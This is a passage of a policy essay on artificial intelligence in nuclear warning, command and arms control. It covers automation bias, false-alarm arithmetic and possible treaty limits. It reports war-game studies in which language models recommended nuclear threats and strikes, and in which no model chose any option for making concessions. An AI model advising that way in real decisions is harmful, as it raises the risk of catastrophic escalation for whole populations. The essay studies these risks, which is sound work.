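Horowitz also gives the main reply to these fears, which is that many of them assume governments will act against their own interests. Leaders want to decide for themselves whether a war escalates, and armed forces want systems that work. The US Air Force chose a crewed design for its new B-21 bomber, and in 2016 the general in charge of the bomber force said he wanted a human involved, particularly for the nuclear mission. Governments have also planned for decades for possibly losing a conventional war, so a faster defeat would not necessarily push them into new nuclear postures.

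*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2026), by the economist David Tan, challenges the idea that fear of catastrophe restrains governments. In its model, two rivals race to build AGI, and a failure by either would ruin both. Because each faces the same disaster whether it leads or follows, the size of the disaster does not affect its choice, and only the prize for winning matters. This result assumes that the loser gets almost nothing and that the rival will press ahead regardless. The model may describe an AI race, but it fits nuclear launch poorly, because a state wins no prize by automating its launches before its rival does. A leader who keeps control of launches avoids one source of accidents even if the rival automates.

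The historical record only partly supports the optimists. Soviet and American leaders wanted to keep control of their weapons, yet both gave some of it up because they feared an attack that would kill them before they could respond. China is the best evidence for the optimists. For decades it had a small force that the United States might have destroyed, yet it kept its warheads in storage and under tight central control. Its leaders evidently worried more about losing command of their weapons than about having them destroyed. China has since built early-warning satellites, and its crews have practised firing before an enemy missile arrives, so its leaders may no longer make the same choice.

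## Does AI in warning and decision-making help or add risk?

Even a leader with sole control of a country's nuclear weapons relies on other people, and increasingly on software, to learn whether an attack is under way. Supporters of AI in this role expect it to detect launches sooner and sort sensor data better, giving an American president more time to decide. The extra time would matter most when a missile's flight is short. If a submarine fired from 4,000 kilometres away, the president might have only four minutes to decide. Software that cut the time needed to confirm the attack from five minutes to one would raise that to eight. Against missiles that fly for half an hour, it would raise the president's time only from 20 minutes to 24.

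In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz argues that extra minutes could also improve the decision, because people under less pressure think more deliberately. Chris McGuire, a former White House and State Department official, goes further in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*: he thinks AI has to run throughout the NC3 system and would greatly help early warning, as long as the president alone decides whether to use nuclear weapons.

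### What the Pentagon uses now

The Pentagon seems to be adopting AI faster in other areas than in nuclear missions. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who study military AI, told War on the Rocks (2026) in June that nuclear uses were "clearly taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. They said some nuclear work continued, such as using AI to protect command networks from cyberattack. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired general who ran the Pentagon's first large AI programme, Project Maven, saw no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into nuclear command networks or formal decision procedures.

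Several American projects focus on warning. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that the arms company Northrop Grumman was developing for the Space Force in 2024. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is a missile, so that operators see fewer false tracks. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has also announced plans for technology that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and find connections that analysts might miss.

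The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* gives a more alarmed account. It reports, from contracts and commanders' statements, that AI is entering the systems that predict a launch and identify what the United States could disable to prevent one, work known as "left of launch". The disagreement with Scharre and Depp is partly about labels. Software that predicts a launch counts as intelligence analysis, which they agree is a priority, but its results would matter most in a nuclear crisis. A prediction could also tempt a president to attack before the rival had fired anything.

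AI in conventional military systems could also influence nuclear decisions. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that an American army corps using the Maven Smart System, a targeting tool, needed 20 people to match a cell that had required more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. US commanders relied heavily on the system against Iran in 2026. Shanahan worries that a president might not know which parts of a briefing came from such software. He wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. Agahi sees the American strike on an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab, which killed more than 150 people, as a warning against acting on AI-generated assessments without checking the intelligence behind them.

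### Learning to recognise an attack that has never happened

Software can learn from test flights what a missile launch looks like, but it would have to learn about nuclear attacks from simulations, which include only the tactics their designers thought of. The record of past crises also has gaps. Zatsepina (2026), in *Waltzing into uncertainty*, notes that governments may have kept many close calls secret, so software trained on the known cases could give biased advice without any sign that cases were missing.

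A rival would also try to deceive the software. It could hide a real launch among harmless signals and save its best tricks for the day of the attack, as it could with decoys. Horowitz adds that a third party might feed the software false signals, which could make one nuclear power think another had attacked. Shanahan expects adversaries to forge video or audio of leaders, so even the political evidence that officers use to judge an alarm could be false.

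Accuracy in tests can also be misleading because attacks are extremely rare. Suppose a warning centre judges 1,000 events a year that might be an attack, such as missile tests, space launches and sensor faults, and a real attack comes once a century. Suppose also that its software recognises 99.9 per cent of real attacks and mistakes one harmless event in 1,000 for an attack.

chance that an alarm is real = real alarms ÷ (real alarms + false alarms)

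Over 100 years the software would almost certainly catch the one real attack, but it would also raise about 100 false alarms, so any given alarm would have about a 1 per cent chance of being real. The table shows how much the software would have to improve.

| Harmless events mistaken for an attack | False alarms in a century | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 1% |
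| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 in a million | 0.1 | 91% |

Engineers could not prove from experience that their software makes fewer than one mistake in a million harmless events. To be 95 per cent confident of that, they would need to see it handle about three million such events without a mistake, which would take 3,000 years at 1,000 events a year.

Using separate sensors is a quicker way to reduce false alarms. If satellites and radars each mistook one harmless event in 1,000 for an attack, and their errors were independent, both would be wrong about the same event only once in a million. Software that merges their data into a single assessment could weaken this protection, because one fault in the software would affect the data from both.

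The chance that an alarm is real also depends on the political situation. Suppose the centre judges 20 events during a week of severe crisis in which the chance of an attack is 10 per cent. If the software mistakes one harmless event in 1,000 for an attack, an alarm that week would have about an 83 per cent chance of being real. But if leaders had misjudged their rival and the chance of an attack was only 0.1 per cent, the alarm would have about a 5 per cent chance of being real. Agahi makes the related point that software may detect a launch well but lack the political and military context to tell whether it is a threat.

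### The false alarm of 1983

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system, Oko, reported an American missile attack. The watch officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the system was malfunctioning. Oko had reported only five missiles, and he thought a real American first strike would use far more. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had caused the false alarm.

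Petrov could not launch anything himself, and his superiors might have doubted the alarm even if he had passed it on as real. Still, his judgment about American strategy kept a false report from going further at a very tense time. Oko did not use machine learning, but Horowitz fears that a government very confident in a newer system might employ fewer watch officers, or that the officers might defer to it. An officer who knew the software was "99.9 per cent accurate" could easily conclude that an alarm had a 99.9 per cent chance of being real, when the chance in the example above would be about 1 per cent.

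### How readily do people follow a machine?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its reliability justifies. A person may follow the machine's bad advice or miss a danger because the machine gave no alert. In 2003, failures in the Patriot air-defence missile system's automated tracking and identification contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Algorithm aversion is the opposite mistake of rejecting a machine's advice despite evidence that it is reliable.

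*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested both tendencies on 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described its source as thoroughly tested or still in training.

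Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds that allowed it. After advice from the algorithm, the chance of switching was about 20 per cent for people who knew least about AI, peaked at 25 per cent for those with moderate knowledge and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it. However, switching is an imperfect measure of bias because some of the advice was correct. The figure for the most knowledgeable also rests on few people, since only 25 participants answered both AI quiz questions correctly.

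In 2025 Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 young people from the earlier survey who had attended university. They estimated that, in the easier rounds, a cadet had an 8 per cent chance of switching to the AI's answer when it was wrong, compared with 18 per cent for someone in the comparison group. The cadets seemed no better at accepting correct advice, but that measure probably counts people who kept their first answer because it was already right. Military training may explain the cadets' advantage, but so may the three years between the surveys, during which AI became much more familiar.

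Neither experiment resembles a missile warning centre, because the advice was wrong about half the time and mistakes had no consequences. Real warning software would be right far more often, which could make automation bias worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Officers who had seen a system work perfectly for years might be the least prepared to doubt it.

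### Language models in simulated crises

Language models such as ChatGPT could affect nuclear decisions without controlling any weapon, for example by summarising intelligence or drafting options. Researchers have tested what these models recommend in simulated crises.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), an early study, compared how 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, and similar teams simulated by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o handled a fictional crisis between American and Chinese ships near Taiwan. The game had no nuclear options. The models' overall choices resembled the experts', but they differed on many individual actions and were sometimes more aggressive. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, while the newer GPT-4o did so for only nine. Telling the models that every player was a pacifist, or an "aggressive sociopath",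 made no significant difference. These models are now long out of date.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at once, with options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a choice with a more escalatory one and told only the side whose choice it had changed.

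| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic nuclear strikes or went further | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | never |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14%, only through simulated accidents |

Each model played only 14 times, counting both sides when it faced a copy of itself, so 7 per cent is a single case. GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in one of its six appearances without a deadline and in all eight with one. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear threats and strikes. GPT-5.2 had the larger nuclear arsenal in the games without a deadline, yet lost every one it played against another model. That fits Jervis's view that resolve matters more than numbers of weapons, but a few games between chatbots are weak evidence about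 governments.

A much larger test produced different results. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, had international relations experts write 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. They gave the scenarios to eight American and Chinese models, varied which country the model was advising, and asked each question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, models recommended nuclear use less than 2 per cent of the time but nuclear threats much more often. The share of answers recommending either nuclear use or threats ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models.

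The answers were also unstable. A model gave the same answer in all five runs to only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. On 24 per cent, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Averaged across the models, nuclear options made up 31 per cent of the answers when the model advised North Korea and 10 per cent when it advised the United States. Some of that difference may reflect sound advice, since the two countries have different strategies.

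GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so their contrasting results must come largely from the design of the tests. Jensen and colleagues asked for one decision, while Payne's games averaged about 16 turns. A model that used nuclear weapons on 2 per cent of its turns would use them at least once in about 28 per cent of games that long. Payne's figure for GPT-5.2 is more than twice that, so the game itself probably encouraged escalation. The models played leaders who could win or lose territory, often by a fixed date, and no one would actually die. Jensen and colleagues' test, however, did not let a model ask for more information or propose talks with conditions.

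No government has announced a plan to give a language model a president's role, and neither study compared its models with human players. A military system with its own instructions and documents could also behave differently, and AI companies have released newer models since. For the ways governments are likely to use these models, the instability of their answers matters more than how often they chose nuclear use. A staff officer who asked a model for options once might treat the answer as settled advice, even though asking again could produce a different one. Officers could reduce that risk by asking many times and reporting the spread of answers.

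### The case for better warning

Supporters of AI can point to human error. In 1988 the combat system of an American warship, the USS Vincennes, correctly identified an Iranian aircraft as a civilian airliner, according to Kahn and colleagues. The crew rejected the identification under extreme stress and shot the airliner down. Software does not get tired, and it can detect odd sensor readings. Agahi thinks detecting them would be especially useful because technical faults have caused several nuclear false alarms. Horowitz adds that armed forces may trust good software too little and ignore a tool that would have exposed a false alarm.

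Zatsepina surveys similar arguments and still thinks the risks outweigh the benefits. She says the benefits depend on transparent algorithms, agreed procedures and mutual trust, which rival nuclear powers rarely have. This is a strong objection to using AI to verify treaties or to help rivals understand each other in a crisis, but a weaker one to software that finds faulty sensors, which a country can use without other countries' cooperation.

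Whether such software made a mistaken launch less likely would also depend on the people using it:

false alarms that people believe = false alarms × chance that they believe each one

If software cut false alarms from ten a decade to one, but officers became 20 times as likely to believe an alarm, they would be fooled twice as often. Engineers can run new software alongside the old system and count how many harmless events each wrongly flags as an attack, but they cannot test in the same way whether the new software would miss a real one. Missing an attack would be less dangerous for the United States than for a country that depends on silos, because US submarines could retaliate even if the warning never came.

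Earlier and more reliable warning would make the United States safer, but wouldn't give it much of an advantage over its rivals. Americans would also be safer if Chinese and Russian warning systems raised fewer false alarms. But reliable warning would help China launch its silo-based missiles before American warheads arrived, and an American government that wanted to be able to destroy those missiles on the ground would see that as a loss.

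## Can the competition be limited?

Governments have agreed on little about AI and nuclear weapons except that a person should decide whether to use the weapons. The table lists the main commitments since 2022.

| Date | Who made it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | The Biden administration | A human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's nuclear decisions |
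| November 2024 | Joe Biden and Xi Jinping | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| December 2024 | US Congress | AI should not weaken the requirement for human action to carry out a president's nuclear order |
| December 2025 | UN General Assembly | Human control and oversight of nuclear command systems |
| November 2026 | Donald Trump and Xi | Humans involved in military decisions made by AI, according to the US Treasury secretary |

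The American promise of 2022, quoted in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, is broader than the 2024 statement because the word "informing" extends it beyond the launch order to warning and analysis. Britain and France have made similar promises. The UN General Assembly resolution in the table, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), takes note of the 2024 statement and the British and French promises but mentions none from Russia. Congress's version, in the defence authorisation act for 2025, is a statement of policy.

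No nuclear-weapon state voted for the UN resolution, according to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026). *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the United States voted against it, although it had already promised much of what the resolution called for. On 4 December 2026, 75 countries that have ratified the treaty banning nuclear weapons repeated the call for human control of these weapons at a conference the nuclear powers did not attend, according to Periódico Zócalo's *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares* (2026).

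The latest understanding on military AI, from Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen, is known mainly from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's description of it on television (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Bessent said AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", while the Chinese state news agency quoted Xi only on keeping AI under human control. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) points out that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

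A country could keep all these promises and still use AI to find a rival's launchers, follow its submarines and guide interceptors, as long as a person ordered the attack. Chinese planners who fear a disarming strike would find little reassurance in knowing that a president rather than an AI system would order it. The pledges also allow extensive use of AI in nuclear work. The commander of US nuclear forces said in March 2026 that AI was "now integral" to his command's mission, according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026).

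### What could inspectors count?

A government would struggle to prove to its rival that it was not seeking counterforce capabilities, because the same sensors and software can find both warships and missile launchers.

Arms control has usually relied on things that inspectors can measure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives the example of two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside, though a 1987 treaty banned only one. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. No comparable measurement shows what an AI system will do. Its owner can also copy or replace it overnight, and letting a rival's inspectors study target-recognition software would help the rival learn to fool it.

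Negotiators could instead limit the weapons that would make use of the tracking. Targeting each of China's 343 silos with two warheads and each of its 132 mobile launchers with eight would take 1,742 warheads, more than the 1,550 that New START allowed before it expired. Such a cap would become less reassuring as tracking improved, because the total would fall to 950 if the United States needed only two warheads per mobile launcher. New START also did not count accurate conventional missiles, which could destroy some launchers.

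### The treaty that limited missile defence

The United States and the Soviet Union once agreed to limit a technology that threatened their ability to retaliate. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, they gave up nationwide missile defence. Each could defend its capital and one field of ICBM silos, with up to 100 interceptors at each site, and in 1974 they cut the limit to one site per country. They also agreed not to develop, test or deploy such defences at sea, in the air, in space or on vehicles. Each side could then keep its ability to retaliate without building extra missiles to overcome the other's defences.

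The treaty was fairly easy to check because it limited interceptors, their launchers and large radars, which satellites could photograph. It did not limit the computers that processed the radar data. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. Moscow did not admit the violation until 1989, and dismantled the radar later.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did not stop the competition in offensive weapons, since the United States and the Soviet Union kept adding multiple warheads to their missiles. It ended in June 2002, six months after President George W. Bush announced that the United States would leave. He argued that it prevented Americans from defending themselves against terrorists and hostile states that had a few missiles. An agreement to limit the tracking of launchers would face the same difficulty, because the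 United States would want the technology to use against North Korea even if it were willing to give it up against China.

No immediate arms race followed. Russia had signed a new treaty cutting deployed warheads only weeks before the ABM Treaty lapsed. But the day after it lapsed, Russia said it was no longer bound by START II, which had never taken effect and would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles. The weapons Russia unveiled in 2018 to get past missile defences suggest that the longer-term damage was greater.

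### Limits on interceptors and submarine hunting

A cap on interceptors would be the closest modern equivalent of the ABM Treaty, and satellites could still verify it. The United States has 44 interceptors, fewer than the 100 the treaty allowed at one site, although the treaty would have forbidden using them to defend the whole country. The Congressional Budget Office's design for Golden Dome includes 180 ground-based interceptors. If each had a 55 per cent chance of success and the United States fired one at each warhead, 44 would stop about 24 warheads and 180 would stop about 99. If China expected a tenth of its arsenal to survive an attack, it would need about 750 more warheads to offset the 75 additional interceptions.

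Staying at 44 interceptors would remove that reason for China to build and keep most of the protection against a small North Korean attack. In return, China could agree not to fill its empty silos and let inspectors check them. Interceptors in orbit would be harder to bargain over. The Pentagon says it will not produce them unless they prove affordable. If they prove unaffordable, Washington would lose little by promising not to deploy them, and Beijing would offer little in return.

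Another proposal would keep American attack submarines out of the areas where a rival's missile submarines patrol. They could then no longer detect a missile submarine as it left port and would have to search for it, which would take months in Stefanick's example. China could watch for violations with its own sensors near its coast, so the United States would not have to reveal where its submarines were.

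The protection might not last long in a crisis, because a submarine moving at 40 km/h can cover 1,000 kilometres in about a day. Choosing the area would also be difficult. The United States is unlikely to stay out of the South China Sea, where it disputes China's claims. It could more easily avoid the small Bohai Gulf, but China's newest submarine missile could reach much of the American west coast from there.

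### Notifications and incident agreements

Horowitz proposes an agreement modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. Governments would share information about autonomous systems in the field and tell each other about accidents, so that a rival would not mistake a malfunction for an attack. He thinks the original agreement reduced the risk of accidental conflict only mildly. An agreement on autonomous systems would have further problems, because outsiders cannot see how much of a system's behaviour is automatic, and governments might hold back information that could help a rival improve its own systems.

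The United States and China already have some of the arrangements they would need to limit the competition. Officers from the two countries met in November to review their rules for encounters at sea and in the air, according to *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Trump and Xi's September summit ended without a formal AI agreement, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy note in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026), but American officials announced a channel for the two governments to warn each other about AI incidents. By mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

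These measures could help prevent a war that neither side wants, and they require little of either side, but they would not make a disarming strike any harder. For example, a call explaining that a drone had malfunctioned near a missile base could keep the other side from treating it as the start of an attack, if its leaders believed the explanation.

### Guarantees built into chips

Some researchers hope to solve the verification problem in hardware. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a security processor, attached to each AI chip, that could prove to outsiders what the chip had done and would do. If two blocs distrusted each other, each could supply its own processor, and the device would lock unless both processors agreed. An international body would oversee the factories, keep a register of chips and test a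 random sample.

Random tests would be more likely to catch large frauds than small ones. Aarne and Petrie calculate that testing one device in 1,000 would give a 63 per cent chance of catching a batch of 1,000 compromised devices, but only about a 10 per cent chance of catching a batch of 100. They accept that some people would probably still get small amounts of unregistered computing power, but say this need not prevent control of the most powerful models.

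Training the largest general-purpose models takes enormous numbers of chips, but software that recognises launchers in satellite images can run on far fewer. Guarantees about chips are therefore better suited to slowing a race towards general-purpose AI than to showing that nobody is doing counterforce work, such as searching for mobile missiles.

### The Rome appeal

In July 2026 Nobel laureates, technologists and nuclear experts met near Rome and adopted the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026). They called for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command and launch systems, and for a coordinated slowdown of the most advanced AI. They did not define "reckless", so a government could describe almost any of its own systems as careful. They also left out tracking and missile defence.

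Their call to prevent cyber operations against nuclear command systems addresses one route to a disarming strike, although a spy's intrusion can look the same as an attacker's. They also want governments to move away from launch on warning. A government that expects to lose its silos and launchers in the first hour will be reluctant to do so, so progress probably depends on restraint in counterforce. Kimball, in an editorial for the Arms Control Association, proposes technical talks on automatic "firebreaks" that would stop AI-enabled actions from leading to nuclear escalation. These would reduce accidents but would not protect anyone's launchers.

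### What the three governments want

At the UN Security Council in September 2026, the American representative rejected global governance of AI, while the Chinese representative called for restrictions and close cooperation, according to the Russian technology site CNews. Trump told the United Nations that the United States was far ahead and meant to stay there. China's position fits its interests because it is behind, and limits on military AI would also protect its growing deterrent.

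Washington is more willing to talk bilaterally. In November, Bessent said he expected a new dialogue with Beijing to cover ways of testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). The two governments also endorsed "strategic stability" earlier in the year, but the Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* explains that Beijing's use of the phrase goes well beyond avoiding nuclear war and includes keeping competition within "proper limits".

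In November, a UN committee approved Russia's own resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57, but the resolution excludes military uses. In Geneva that month, the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules on autonomous weapons, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). Governments at the talks agreed only to work towards an accord by 2028.

### The case against restraint

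The most common objection to limiting the competition is that rivals would cheat. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out this logic for a race to AGI. Each of two rivals gets 3 points if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each rival scores higher by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and end up worse off than if both had held back.

They reply that a government can influence its rival's choice. If China would certainly race whenever the United States did, the United States would score higher on average by holding back as long as the chance that China would do the same was above two-thirds. The required chance falls if being cheated does less harm. If the country that held back alone got 1.5 points instead of nothing, because its submarines could still retaliate, a chance above one-third would be enough. The points are only illustrative,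 but they show why a secure second strike makes it safer for the United States to try restraint. Cheating on software alone would also not disarm anyone, because a disarming strike would need satellites, interceptors and submarines that would take years to build and be hard to hide.

Allies might doubt American protection if Washington stopped trying to limit the damage from a nuclear war, and some might want their own nuclear weapons. An agreement could ease some of this concern by exempting the shorter-range defences that protect cities such as Seoul and Tokyo. Such defences are hard to define. In 1997 American and Russian negotiators agreed to classify a defence as shorter-range based partly on the speed of the targets used to test it, but their agreement never took effect. The United States could also reassure allies with stronger conventional forces, although those would include some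 of the sensors that worry China.

A third objection is that AI will keep improving whatever agreements governments sign. Fujimoto and Benz note that negotiations are slow and that the technology may change before the talks finish. They suggest that it may be too early for formal limits and that confidence-building measures should come first. Caps on interceptors and warheads would be less affected, because they would not depend on how good the software was. Radar satellites are the hardest case, because companies will keep launching them for customers who want to watch ships, crops and floods. An agreement on military AI would not stop a government from buying the images and searching them for missile launchers.
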